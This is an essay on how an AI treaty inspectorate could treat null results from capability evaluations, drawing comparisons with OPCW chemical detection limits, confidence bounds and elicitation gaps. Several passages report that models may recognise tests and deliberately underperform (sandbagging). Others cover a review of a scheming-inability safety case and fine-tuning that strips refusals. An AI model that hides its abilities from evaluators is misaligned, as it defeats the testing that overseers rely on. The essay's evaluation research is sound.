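# Safety margins and burden of proof when AI capability tests can show presence but not absence

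## What a chemical test settles and what a capability test leaves open

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests to learn whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. If states agreed by treaty to ban models with such a capability, inspectors would have to rely largely on the same tests to enforce the ban. A model that performs the task has the capability, but when a model fails, testers can't tell from the result alone whether it is unable to do the task or they tested it the wrong way.

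Capability tests can show that an AI model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and treaty drafters can respond in several ways. They can fix in advance how hard the testers must try. They can leave a safety margin by starting restrictions at a measured level well below the one they mean to prohibit. They can treat a model as capable once inspectors have established certain other facts about it, or they can put a burden of proof on the state that built it. Each option has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how strong the evidence is when a test finds no capability. Chemical tests in arms control are a useful comparison because "we looked and did not find it" has a precise meaning there.

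### Identifying a banned chemical

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It does this in part by taking samples at chemical plants and other sites and testing them for the chemicals listed in the convention's schedules. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors split each sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected state, two are for on-site analysis, and five are kept in reserve for outside laboratories. If outside analysis is needed, at least two independent laboratories do it.

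The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the mixture so that each component emerges at a characteristic time, called the retention time. The spectrometer then records the masses of the component's fragments, and the analyst compares the pattern with a library of known compounds. The OPCW's library covers more than 5,000 compounds. The method usually works down to parts per million. Liquid chromatography suits some chemicals better. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) names the gas and liquid versions as the two techniques that the OPCW's designated laboratories mainly use.

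A library match alone does not identify a chemical. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe a sample their laboratory received in an OPCW proficiency test. The library gave a strong match to 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with a stated probability of 85%. But when the chemists made that compound and ran it through the same instrument, it came out at a different time and had a different spectrum. The library entry was wrong, and the unknown was 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide, a breakdown product of mustard agent with the same chemical formula but a different structure. Two further techniques and a reference sample of the right compound settled the identification. Laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW work to this standard, which requires two or more techniques to agree and the unknown to match an authentic specimen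 under the same conditions. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that a laboratory keeps its status only by passing such proficiency tests regularly.

Evidence of this quality can support a grave accusation. After the 2013 attacks in Syria, the OPCW authorised a Dutch and a German laboratory to examine tissue from a woman who had died with symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans and colleagues, 2017) reports that the laboratories used several forms of mass spectrometry and found various products that sarin leaves in the body.

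That is presence. For absence, chemists need one more idea, the detection limit. An instrument gives slightly varying readings even for a blank, a sample that contains none of the chemical, so analysts begin by measuring blanks over and over. Call the average blank reading *m* and the standard deviation of the readings *s*. The Analytical Methods Committee's *The edge of reason* (2019) sets out the usual calculation, which assumes roughly normal errors and the same spread at low concentrations as in a blank:

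- critical value = *m* + 1.645*s*
- detection limit = *m* + 3.3*s*

A reading above the critical value counts as a detection because a blank gives one only 5% of the time. The detection limit is the true amount that would produce such a reading 95% of the time. The JCGM's *detection limit*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, likewise defines the term by the probabilities of falsely claiming presence and falsely claiming absence, and notes a recommended default of 5% for each.

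If blanks average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 parts per million, the critical value is about 0.5 and the detection limit about 1. A laboratory that reads 0.2 and reports "not detected" is telling the client, with at least 95% confidence, that the sample holds less than 1 part per million, which is specific enough to use in a treaty.

The claim "no sarin above 1 part per million" depends on an accurate detection limit. If readings drift from day to day and the analysts measured their blanks in one session, the true limit may be much higher than the calculated one. The claim also covers only a chemical that somebody thought to look for. The OPCW warns that its library may lack the compound that a plant is making, and Koester and colleagues point out that the schedule entry covering sarin describes a class of hundreds of chemicals. "No scheduled chemical" is therefore a less firm claim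 than "no sarin above 1 part per million".

### The sample and the country

A chemical test can detect only what is in the sample, and inspectors can sample only the places they reach. When Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. From 2014 onward, the OPCW was unable to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW has said it has reason to believe that there are another 100 sites, Newsday reported in May 2026. That month, with the support of the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's, inspectors reached some of the undeclared locations and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2026).

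An AI treaty would also have this problem. Testing a declared model gives no information about another model in an undeclared data centre, and better tests won't change that. Unlike a chemical test, a capability test also leaves doubt about the declared model itself, because it can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

### What a capability evaluation measures

For a treaty's purposes, a capability is what someone competent can get a model to do, whether or not the model does it by default. Testers elicit a capability, or draw it out, by writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, letting it try many times, or training it further on similar problems. To test whether a model can help make a weapon without making one, inspectors use proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen to represent the hazardous one. The result is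 a score, usually the share of attempts that succeeded.

If the model does the tasks, that mostly settles whether it has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that a success conclusively establishes the capability and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Some doubt remains about which capability the success shows. As they note, performance in one setting may not carry over to another, and the step from the proxy task to the real hazard is always an assumption. A model could also have memorised the answers to a leaked test. Inspectors can address these problems by ordinary means, such as writing new tasks.

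A null result, a test in which the capability did not appear, is much harder to use. It covers only the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that the testers tried. According to Barnett and Thiergart, there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of a model's capabilities, and further training, better supporting software or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. Evaluations therefore set no upper bound on what a model can do. The difference between the capability a test elicits and the capability better methods would elicit is called the elicitation gap, and in some past cases it has been very large.

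Software testing has a similar limit. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An ordinary program accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so passing a test shows only that the program handled the tested inputs correctly. Tests of an AI model also leave out whole methods of elicitation, including some not yet invented at the time of the test.

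Chemists work out a detection limit for sarin by testing samples of known content. The closest equivalent in AI is a positive control, a model that testers know has the capability and that they test in exactly the same way. If the procedure misses the capability there, a null result on any other model is close to worthless. If the procedure finds it, that is some reassurance, but two models may need quite different handling before they show what they can do. A chemist can add a measured dose of a chemical to the soil in question and see whether the instrument detects it. Training a capability into a model doesn't give testers the same check, because it produces a different model and they already know how to reach a capability they put there.

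Unlike sarin, a model might also react to being tested. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model would recognise a test for hacking skills and deliberately do badly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

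### How widely experts share this view

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about AI safety, but a broader group has reached a similar conclusion. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading developers and government safety institutes. It states that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a sentence that also appears in the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 text adds that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report*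 records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

The *Consensus* and Barnett and Thiergart agree that current tests cannot rule out a capability, but they disagree about whether research could change that. "Not yet" suggests a gap that research might close, and the *Consensus* lists better elicitation and ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities as work to be done. Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing cannot close the gap as long as evaluation means watching what a model does. A treaty drafter need not take sides, because in either case the inspectors who start work when the treaty takes effect will have tests that cannot rule out a capability.

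Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for human misuse, where testers only have to be better at drawing out a model's capabilities than the people they are worried about. If a strong team finds nothing dangerous, it could clear the model for misuse by amateurs. This is of limited help to a treaty, because the party most likely to break the treaty is a state. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators would match a state's resources and expertise, and a state that built the model also holds its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and can go on training it long after the inspectors leave. The exception also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester found.

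### State A declares a model

In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans any model that succeeds at 10% or more of attempts on an agreed set of proxy tasks under the best elicitation available. State A has trained and declared a model, M. The inspectorate, the treaty body that tests models and checks declarations, must decide whether to clear M.

The treaty's banned threshold is a 10% success rate, so one success shows only that M can do a task of this kind, and the inspectorate still has to find out how often. The words "best elicitation available" cause more trouble, because no test directly measures the success rate they refer to. The inspectorate can only measure M's rate under the elicitation its own staff managed, and, leaving aside luck in the attempts, that rate cannot exceed the one in the treaty. A measured rate clearly above 10% therefore shows that M is banned, while a rate below 10%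 is compatible with M being either lawful or banned.

The rules that a treaty might add to cope with this have a vocabulary of their own:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Declaring state | The treaty party that reports a model and answers for it; here, State A |
| Trigger level | The measured level, lower than the banned threshold, at which the treaty's restrictions begin |
| Margin | The distance between the trigger level and the banned threshold |
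| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations) |
| Presumption of capability | A rule that treats a model as having the capability once inspectors establish some other fact, such as a large training compute; it is rebuttable if evidence can overturn it |
| Burden of proof | The rule that says which party loses if the evidence leaves the question open |
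| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be to discharge the burden |

The inspectorate can make two kinds of error about M. A false clearance occurs if it clears M and M has the banned capability. State A may then lawfully run a model the treaty was meant to stop. A false bar occurs if it restricts M and M lacks the capability. State A then loses the use of a harmless model, and other states learn that an honest declaration can do them serious harm. On the same evidence, a rule that makes clearance harder will prevent some false clearances but cause more false bars. Better tests can reduce both, which is why Song and colleagues expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins.

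In chemical inspections, false positives are among the OPCW's biggest worries because announcing a scheduled chemical that is not there has serious political consequences. Capability tests can easily miss abilities that a model has. They seldom credit a model with abilities it lacks, so most mistaken bans under an AI treaty would come from the rules that drafters add to compensate for the tests' weakness.

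## How much a failed attempt to draw out a capability proves

The inspectorate tests State A's model, M. It draws 60 tasks at random from the agreed set and gives M one attempt at each, and M fails all 60. M could still be unlawful. It might succeed on a substantial share of attempts and have failed these 60 by chance, or it might succeed often, but only under elicitation methods that the testers didn't try. More attempts would reduce the first doubt but hardly affect the second, so each needs its own calculation.

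### Too few attempts

Let *p* be M's chance of success on each attempt under the testers' methods. Suppose for now that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a value of *p* is ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that survives:

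- upper bound at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 attempts the bound is about 4.9%. The shortcut 3/*n* gives 5%, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff also use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered. The shortcut overstates the bound when there are few attempts. For ten straight failures it gives 30%, while the actual bound is 26%.

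M's bound is well under the treaty's 10% threshold, and 29 straight failures would have been enough to get below it. A treaty with a 1% threshold would require 299 straight failures, and one with a 0.1% threshold would require 2,995.

An agent can fail every run of a short test on a task it is sometimes able to solve. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified agents made eight more runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven at least once. The study does not credit the modifications for these successes, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

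M can succeed once in 60 attempts and still pass at the 5% standard. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the observed successes are improbably few. If M's rate were exactly 10%, it would have no successes in 60 attempts 0.2% of the time, at most one 1.4% of the time, and at most two 5.3% of the time. Two successes would therefore be too many for M to pass.

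They also calculate the test's power, the chance that it clears a model that deserves to be cleared. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass the 60-attempt test 88% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5%, which is also lawful, would pass only 19% of the time. With 20 attempts, even failing every one would not be enough to clear a model, because a model at the threshold would fail all 20 about 12% of the time. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting a capability as absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. This is serious for treaty drafters because those evaluations fell short on the number of attempts, which is easier to get right than the methods.

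Testers can save effort by checking the evidence after every attempt. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible success rates, say 10% and 1%. Each failure multiplies a running ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the ratio reaches 19, the testers stop and clear the model. If it falls to 1/19, they stop and refuse. These limits keep the chances of wrongly clearing and wrongly refusing a model to about 5% each. The testers would clear M after 31 straight failures, or after 56 failures if it succeeded once. If M's true rate were 1%, the test would take about 40 attempts on average, against 61 for a fixed-length test with the same error limits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

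The sequential test also settles in advance when testing ends. Otherwise State A could press the inspectorate to stop as soon as the record looked good, and stopping then would invalidate the ordinary bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) likewise says that an auditor of software that flags AI-written text needs a sequential method if the decision to stop depends on the results.

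When a treaty bans several capabilities, testing each one separately raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. For a model at the threshold on five capabilities, each tested at the 5% standard, that chance is about 23%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of the five tests must meet a 1% standard, which takes 44 straight failures instead of 29. Simes's is more lenient, ranking the five results and holding the strongest to 1%, the next to 2%, and so on up to 5%. The inspectorate needs a correction if it publishes a separate finding of absence for each capability. It doesn't need one if it only clears models that pass all five tests, because a model with a banned capability would still have to pass the test for that capability.

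*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections for experiments on whether AI helps people do harm. These experiments start from the hypothesis that it doesn't, so a stricter standard makes it harder to report a danger and can hide real risks. This advice doesn't conflict with using a strict standard in a test that starts from the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because strictness there makes it harder to declare the model safe. A treaty therefore has to name the starting hypothesis as well as the percentage.

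### Attempts that depend on one another

Now suppose the inspectorate had used only 20 tasks and let M try each one three times, and M had again failed all 60 attempts. If M always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the second and third tries add nothing, and the inspectorate has only 20 independent results. The upper bound is then 13.9%, which is above the banned threshold, so the inspectorate can no longer clear M on a score of 0 out of 60.

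Most real cases lie somewhere between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model, gives the standard correction. If attempts come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have correlation *ρ*:

- effective number of attempts = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With three tries per task and a correlation of 0.5, M's 60 attempts count as 30 independent ones, and the bound is 9.5%, which barely passes. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when groups are large. If testers write 25 prompts from each template and the correlation is 0.1, the effective sample is about 70% smaller than the nominal one. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and prefers a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

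A test report with this problem would give a total without its breakdown. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four harmful results on 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate the harm rate per prompt but not the rate per response, although users receive individual responses. Across nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how results were correlated. An inspectorate should refuse "0 of 60" on its own and ask for the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the result of every attempt.

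Results for each task also show differences that an average hides. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, which is not its success rate on any task. Under the treaty's definition, a model that always succeeded at one task in 20 and never at the others would have a rate of 5% and be lawful. Whether drafters can accept that depends on which task the model can do.

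A single attempt also differs from real use, because a user would keep trying. At a success rate of 4.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 39% in ten independent attempts and 95% in 60. The treaty has to define an "attempt" as either one run or a series of runs.

For long tasks, how much a failed attempt proves also depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. Testers sometimes divide such a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The 40 failures support a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends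 the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps its progress. If testers report milestone scores without saying whether the model keeps its progress after a failure, readers can't tell which limit applies.

Even the smaller figure holds only if there is no other route to the goal and the attempts did not fail for a shared, hidden reason. A missing tool, for example, would make every attempt fail, even though most might succeed with it.

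### The wrong methods

The 4.9% bound applies to M's success rate under the methods the inspectorate used, not to the probability that M is unlawful. It would be 4.9% even if those methods were useless. To calculate the probability that M has the banned capability from a null result, the inspectorate also needs the prior, which is the probability it gave to M having the capability before the test, and *q1*, the chance that the procedure finds the capability if the model has it.

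Assume that the procedure never finds a capability that isn't there. Bayes' rule then gives:

- probability of capability after a null result = prior × (1 − *q1*) / [prior × (1 − *q1*) + (1 − prior)]

If 30 of 100 models like M have the capability, a procedure with a *q1* of 0.9 finds 27 of them and misses three. The other 70 models also pass, so three of the 73 models that pass are dangerous, or 4.1%. If *q1* is 0.5, the procedure misses 15, and 15 of the 85 models that pass are dangerous, or 17.6%. The test report for a model that passes could contain the same 60 failed attempts in either case.

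| *q1* | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 13.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

State A and a rival state will disagree about the prior, and statistics can't settle that. They can at least agree that a null result multiplies the odds that M is capable by 1 − *q1*, whatever those odds were. The inspectorate can publish that factor and let each party apply it to its own prior odds. How low the final probability must be is a separate question, which depends on how much harm wrongly clearing M would do compared with wrongly barring it.

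Kaur measures the factor in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the odds. If there are no false positives, a null result is worth one bit when *q1* is 0.5, and a *q1* of 0.9 makes it worth 3.3. Kaur also allows for false positives with *q0*, the chance that the procedure reports the problem in a model that doesn't have it. A null result then multiplies the odds by (1 − *q1*)/(1 − *q0*). If *q1* is 0.9 and *q0* is 0.1, it is worth 3.17 bits. If both are 0.9, it is worth nothing, because the procedure is equally likely to give a null result whether or not the model has the problem.

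This is why Kaur objects to judging a test by its "attack success rate", the share of attempts that provoke harmful output. A procedure that succeeds against nearly every model may be poor at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones. For M, a high *q0* might come from a lenient scorer or from tasks whose answers had leaked. Such false positives are rare in capability tests, so most of the uncertainty will usually be about *q1*.

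Making a test more discriminating can also take less effort than making it larger. Kaur considers a passive benchmark, a fixed list of prompts, used to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts provides 0.38 bits of evidence. Matching the 3.17 bits from the skilled testers' campaign above would take roughly 4,400 prompts. These *q* values are illustrative rather than measured from any real team, so the comparison shows only what good elicitation could be worth.

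Kaur's larger argument is that critics have gone too far in calling clean results worthless. At a suspected harm rate of 1%, again tested against half that rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits of evidence, compared with 2.8 bits from a run with one harmful output. This comparison is less striking than it sounds because the run with one harmful output also points towards safety, since the more dangerous model should have produced about five. Kaur also accepts that a null result from a benchmark, however many prompts it has, is almost worthless for showing that no elicitation could produce the output. The treaty's threshold refers to the best elicitation available, so this limitation applies to M unless the inspectorate can show that its own methods have a high *q1*.

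Repeating a test raises *q1* only if the repetition is a separate trial. In Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the reply to the last, has completed one trial. A second trial needs a different operator, who starts again with no information from the first. Suppose two teams each have a *q1* of 0.5 and work independently. If both find nothing, the probability that M is capable falls from 30% to 9.7%. If the second team used the first team's prompts and tools, the probability stays close to 17.6%, the figure after one team finds nothing. A report that lists two teams should therefore also list what they shared.

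### Measuring *q1* with a positive control

*q1* can't be measured on M, because nobody knows whether M has the capability. Testers have to estimate it by running the whole procedure on positive controls, preferably without telling the elicitors which models are controls, and counting how often it succeeds. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, and that without it nobody can judge how much a null result proves. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise found that it is hard to infer from real evaluations how sensitive they are. This is the argument for a treaty rule that requires positive controls.

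A handful of controls is too few to estimate *q1* precisely. If the inspectorate's procedure finds the capability in nine controls out of ten, the natural estimate of *q1* is 0.9, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as low as 0.61. With the 30% prior, a *q1* of 0.61 would leave a 14% chance that M is capable, compared with 4.1% for a *q1* of 0.9. To establish with the same confidence that *q1* is at least 0.9, the inspectorate would need to find the capability in 29 controls out of 29, by the same arithmetic that required 29 failures from M. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether models that underperform on purpose could be caught, used ten specially built models and one team of testers, and acknowledges that it could not estimate detection rates from them.

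The larger difficulty is that *q1* may not carry over from the controls to M. One kind of control is a model trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to recover the ability without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) lists several ways these models may differ from natural cases. The internal mechanism that hides the ability may be different. The method only covers abilities that some prompt could reach, and it doesn't represent a developer who deliberately protects a hidden ability against further training. Kaur adds that if M behaves differently when it detects a test and the controls do not, the *q1* from the controls will be too high.

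Some of this would be visible in a test report. It would be a bad sign if every control came from one small base model while M was much larger, or if the people who hid the capability also chose the methods for finding it. It would also be a bad sign if the first prompt anyone tried drew out the capability in every control, since that would be little evidence about a model that needed weeks of work. A more direct warning would be transcripts in which M remarks that it is probably being tested and the controls never do. But a report with none of these signs does not establish that *q1* transfers to M. The inspectorate has to assume some resemblance between the controls and M, and should lower its figure for *q1* in case that assumption is wrong.

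*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme against their developers. Two members weighed the evidence in this way, asking how much more likely each item would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The exercise helped them structure their thinking, but they did not find its results useful. The likelihoods were highly subjective, the items overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

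This is a good reason not to let a treaty depend on a single calculated probability. It is less of an objection to measuring *q1*, since a hit rate on blind controls replaces at least one of those subjective likelihoods with a count. The formula is most useful when the inspectorate runs it over a range of *q1* values. If M would be acceptable at a *q1* of 0.9 but not at 0.6, and the control results are consistent with both, the test has not shown whether M is acceptable.

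### Methods that arrive after the test

Both calculations describe the test that took place, and no number of attempts or controls allows for better elicitation that arrives a month later.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, on two simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This shows how soon a null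 result about a named model can go out of date, but not that the April testers missed anything, since the model had changed.

The April report also contained a warning sign that an inspectorate should look for. AISI had limited each run to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still climbing at that limit. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the model could have done better with a bigger budget. If they have levelled off, a bigger budget with the same methods probably won't help, though a different method still might. No report can account for a technique that nobody has invented, so the inspectorate can only state what its finding covers: the version of M, the date, the methods and the budget.

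## How much capability past tests have missed

The inspectorate can state exactly how it tested M, but it still has to judge how much better M might do under other methods. Researchers estimate this by testing one model in two ways and comparing the scores. An untried method might score higher still, so each comparison gives a minimum for the elicitation gap, and only for that model and those tasks. The gap can come from better software around the model, more attempts, longer reasoning, further training, or a technique invented after the model's release.

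### An early estimate

An early survey, now mostly of historical interest, expressed the gap as training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Scores on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have no common scale, so they estimated how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute *C′* does without it, then:

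- compute-equivalent gain = *C′*/*C*

Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques had a gain equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training they needed usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run.

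Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in individual figures. The gains were also narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. A drafter can't convert such figures into a success rate on proxy tasks. Adding them to a 2026 model's score would also be a mistake, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release.

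### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies tools, keeps track of earlier work and may make the model plan first or check its results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 6.

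The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Chance would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may mean little. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the effects of tools and structure are hard to separate. A treaty doesn't need to separate them, because both are part of elicitation. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

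Starace also cites a gap of similar size from 2025. Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in a software benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

Sometimes a change of scaffold makes no difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in 14.5%. METR had already put work into its own scaffolds, so the result mainly suggests that the gap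 between two good scaffolds can be close to zero.

Scaffolds also change how much it costs to complete a task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that a scaffold built for the benchmark sometimes matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They caution that such scaffolds may work well only on their own benchmark, and some models did worse with them than with the general one. Even so, an inspectorate with a fixed budget could miss a capability that a state with a better scaffold can afford to use routinely.

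### More attempts and longer reasoning

The most systematic evidence concerns how long testers let a model work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when they ran short of room. For five of the benchmarks, the study gives the average gain over the largest budget in common use:

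| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
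| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two large averages cover wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The small gains in software are measured from the big budgets testers already use there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. A drafter could conclude that the gap in software was negligible or large, depending on which figure they saw.

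HealthBench scores stopped rising well within the usual budget. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that rise comes from counting the best of ten, which a treaty would do only if it defined an attempt as a series of runs. But the result shows that a score can level off under one method while another method can still raise it.

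Hacking tasks have produced larger gaps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and an average run at the higher limit cost about $10. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, one doubling would lift a model from 4.9%, the highest success rate that M's 60 failures allow, to just above the treaty's 10% threshold.

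A small token budget hurts most on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a corporate and an industrial network and found no budget at which performance stopped rising.

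AISI has established the link between task length and tokens only for hacking and software tasks, and even there more tokens do not always help. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, METR's preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

### Further training

OpenAI has published an experiment that closely imitates the further training a state could give its own model. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to do better at biology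 and hacking.

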